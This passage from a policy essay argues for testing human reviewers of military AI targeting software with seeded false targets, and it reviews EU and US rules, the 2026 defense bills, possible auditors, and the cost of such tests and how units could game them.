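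If each barrier fails once in 1,000 times, a single barrier would let through about three false targets a year. Two barriers would let through about one every 340 years, but only if they fail independently. If both rely on the same list of seeded cases and someone leaves a case off that list, both will fail on that case.

Testing the whole chain is more dangerous because the false target has to travel further, so such a test belongs in an exercise with no connection to real weapons. Seeding also doesn't suit fast engagements, where there may be no time to remove a false target and a crew distracted by one could miss a real missile.

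### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard their output or stop them. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, two competent people must normally each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the act doesn't set the share of errors that reviewers must catch, and awareness alone didn't stop the students in Skitka's experiment from following many wrong instructions. The act also doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

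The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to train users to reduce the risk of automation bias, to test systems rigorously for well-defined uses, and to use methods that others can audit. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't provide for inspections or set numerical standards.

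Congress could go further in the 2027 defense authorization bill. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of mid-October, only the Senate committee had approved that chamber's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The more detailed Senate text would require training in how to question and override an AI system's output, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, as Liang reports. The repository could include cases where someone caught a wrong target at the last moment. The bill would also write Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer weaken the directive by rewriting it (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen.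 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

The Senate text draws on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Before the Pentagon fielded a system, officials would have to verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. A seeded test would be a good demonstration, but the bill doesn't require one. Each verification would be valid for three years, during which the software and its users could change a lot.

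The Coons-Reed bill also seems to have been written mainly with weapons in mind. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer might apply that exemption to targeting software. The bill sorts weapons by their risk to human life, but other AI by its use of private data and its importance to the mission. Software that recommends buildings as targets could therefore rank as high-risk because its failure would hamper the mission, but not because it might recommend a school.

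The House bill is clearer on this point. According to Just Security, it would make the Pentagon extend its policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. That language plainly covers Maven. A law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's detail would be stronger than either bill.

Other senators have proposed tests that come closer to measuring review. Adam Schiff's bill would have testers assess how people and machines work together in places with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow some autonomous weapons only if they made no more errors than trained operators, which tests the machine but not the person checking it. Just Security notes that the bills don't specify how much time or information reviewers need, and that few would require reports on overreliance.

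Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defense. It bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers. For a drone attack, five seconds is better than none, and ARI acknowledges that time alone isn't enough. But if Congress applied the same rule to target folders, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, and a force could cite the five seconds as proof of a proper review.

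Congress could also write a test of human reviewers into existing law. According to LawAI, last year's defense authorization act already requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. One added sentence could require the Pentagon to measure how many wrong recommendations the users of each targeting system catch, and how many correct ones they reject, when they review at working speed.

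### Who could check the results

Targeting takes place on classified networks, so the public can't do the checking. Each of the possible auditors has access to different evidence.

| Auditor | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier, such as OpenAI | Requests to its model, if it keeps logs | Can't follow what happens to the answers |
| Software supplier, such as Palantir | What users open and approve, if its software records this | Would be judging its own product |
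| DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office | Classified systems, exercises and operators | Belongs to the Pentagon and faces a large budget cut |
| Pentagon inspector general | Records and staff across the department | The Secretary of Defense can block audits of sensitive operations |
| Congress and its auditors | Classified reports, testimony and documents | Depend largely on what the Pentagon hands over |

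The audit would need more than one auditor. DOT&E is the best choice to write the seeded cases, since it has cleared staff and doesn't answer to the command under test. The software supplier could deliver the logs but shouldn't grade them. The inspector general could check whether the cases were realistic and whether anyone had warned the reviewers. If the Secretary blocked the audit, the law would require the inspector general to tell Congress.

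Congress would need the catch rates, the number of cases and every waiver. The Coons-Reed bill already provides for an annual report to the defense committees until 2037, and that report could include them.

### Secrecy, gaming and cost

The Pentagon has good reason to keep some results secret. An enemy who learned that reviewers rarely notice a certain kind of false signal could use it to trick US forces into striking a school. The overall catch rate reveals much less, so the Pentagon could publish it, or at least say whether reviewers met the minimum, and send Congress the results for each type of error in a classified annex.

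A unit could also meet its performance goals without reviewing better. It might ask for easy cases, share a list of known seeded cases, or slow down only when it expects a test. Testers from outside the command can prevent most of this by drawing on real past errors, using each case once per unit, and never announcing a test. They can't entirely prevent reviewers from getting better at spotting seeded cases than real errors. A widening gap between results on the seeded cases and results from the random sample of approved targets would be a warning sign.

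The tests would take 2% of the reviewers' time. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock provide 240 hours a day, and 20 seeded targets at 14.4 minutes each would use 4.8 of those hours. Writing the cases would take more work. If each case took an analyst a full day, writing 20 a day would occupy 20 analysts, as many as the whole targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. Several commands could divide this work by sharing a library of cases.

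Commanders may also want to suspend testing when a war starts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials switched off threat image projection at US airports because they feared delays and panic if screeners took an artificial threat for a real one, according to the Government Accountability Office. They began bringing it back in 2003. Suspending the tests of targeting review in the same way would stop measurement when the pace was highest and errors were most likely. The contract could let a commander suspend the tests in writing for a few days, with notice to Congress.

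Enemies may not accept similar limits. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that others can verify. This makes sense for a ban on a useful weapon. It applies less to measuring errors, because a force that strikes a flour warehouse by mistake also wastes a missile. The argument has more weight for the workload limits and the rule for stopping, which do have military disadvantages.

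### Should a supplier police a military?

The terms above don't require a supplier to judge any strike. The Pentagon would promise to run the tests and accept the consequences, and the supplier would receive only a certificate from DOT&E showing whether reviewers had met the minimum. If the certificate didn't arrive, the supplier could notify Congress and, after a set period, decline to renew the contract. It would have no power to switch off a model during a battle.

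A supplier may not be able to get even that. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A company that insists on seeded tests can lose the work to a rival that doesn't, and the June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gives it another reason not to ask. A law would avoid this problem because the Pentagon would have to run the tests whichever company supplied the software. It would also leave the policing to elected officials, who critics of company control say should do it.
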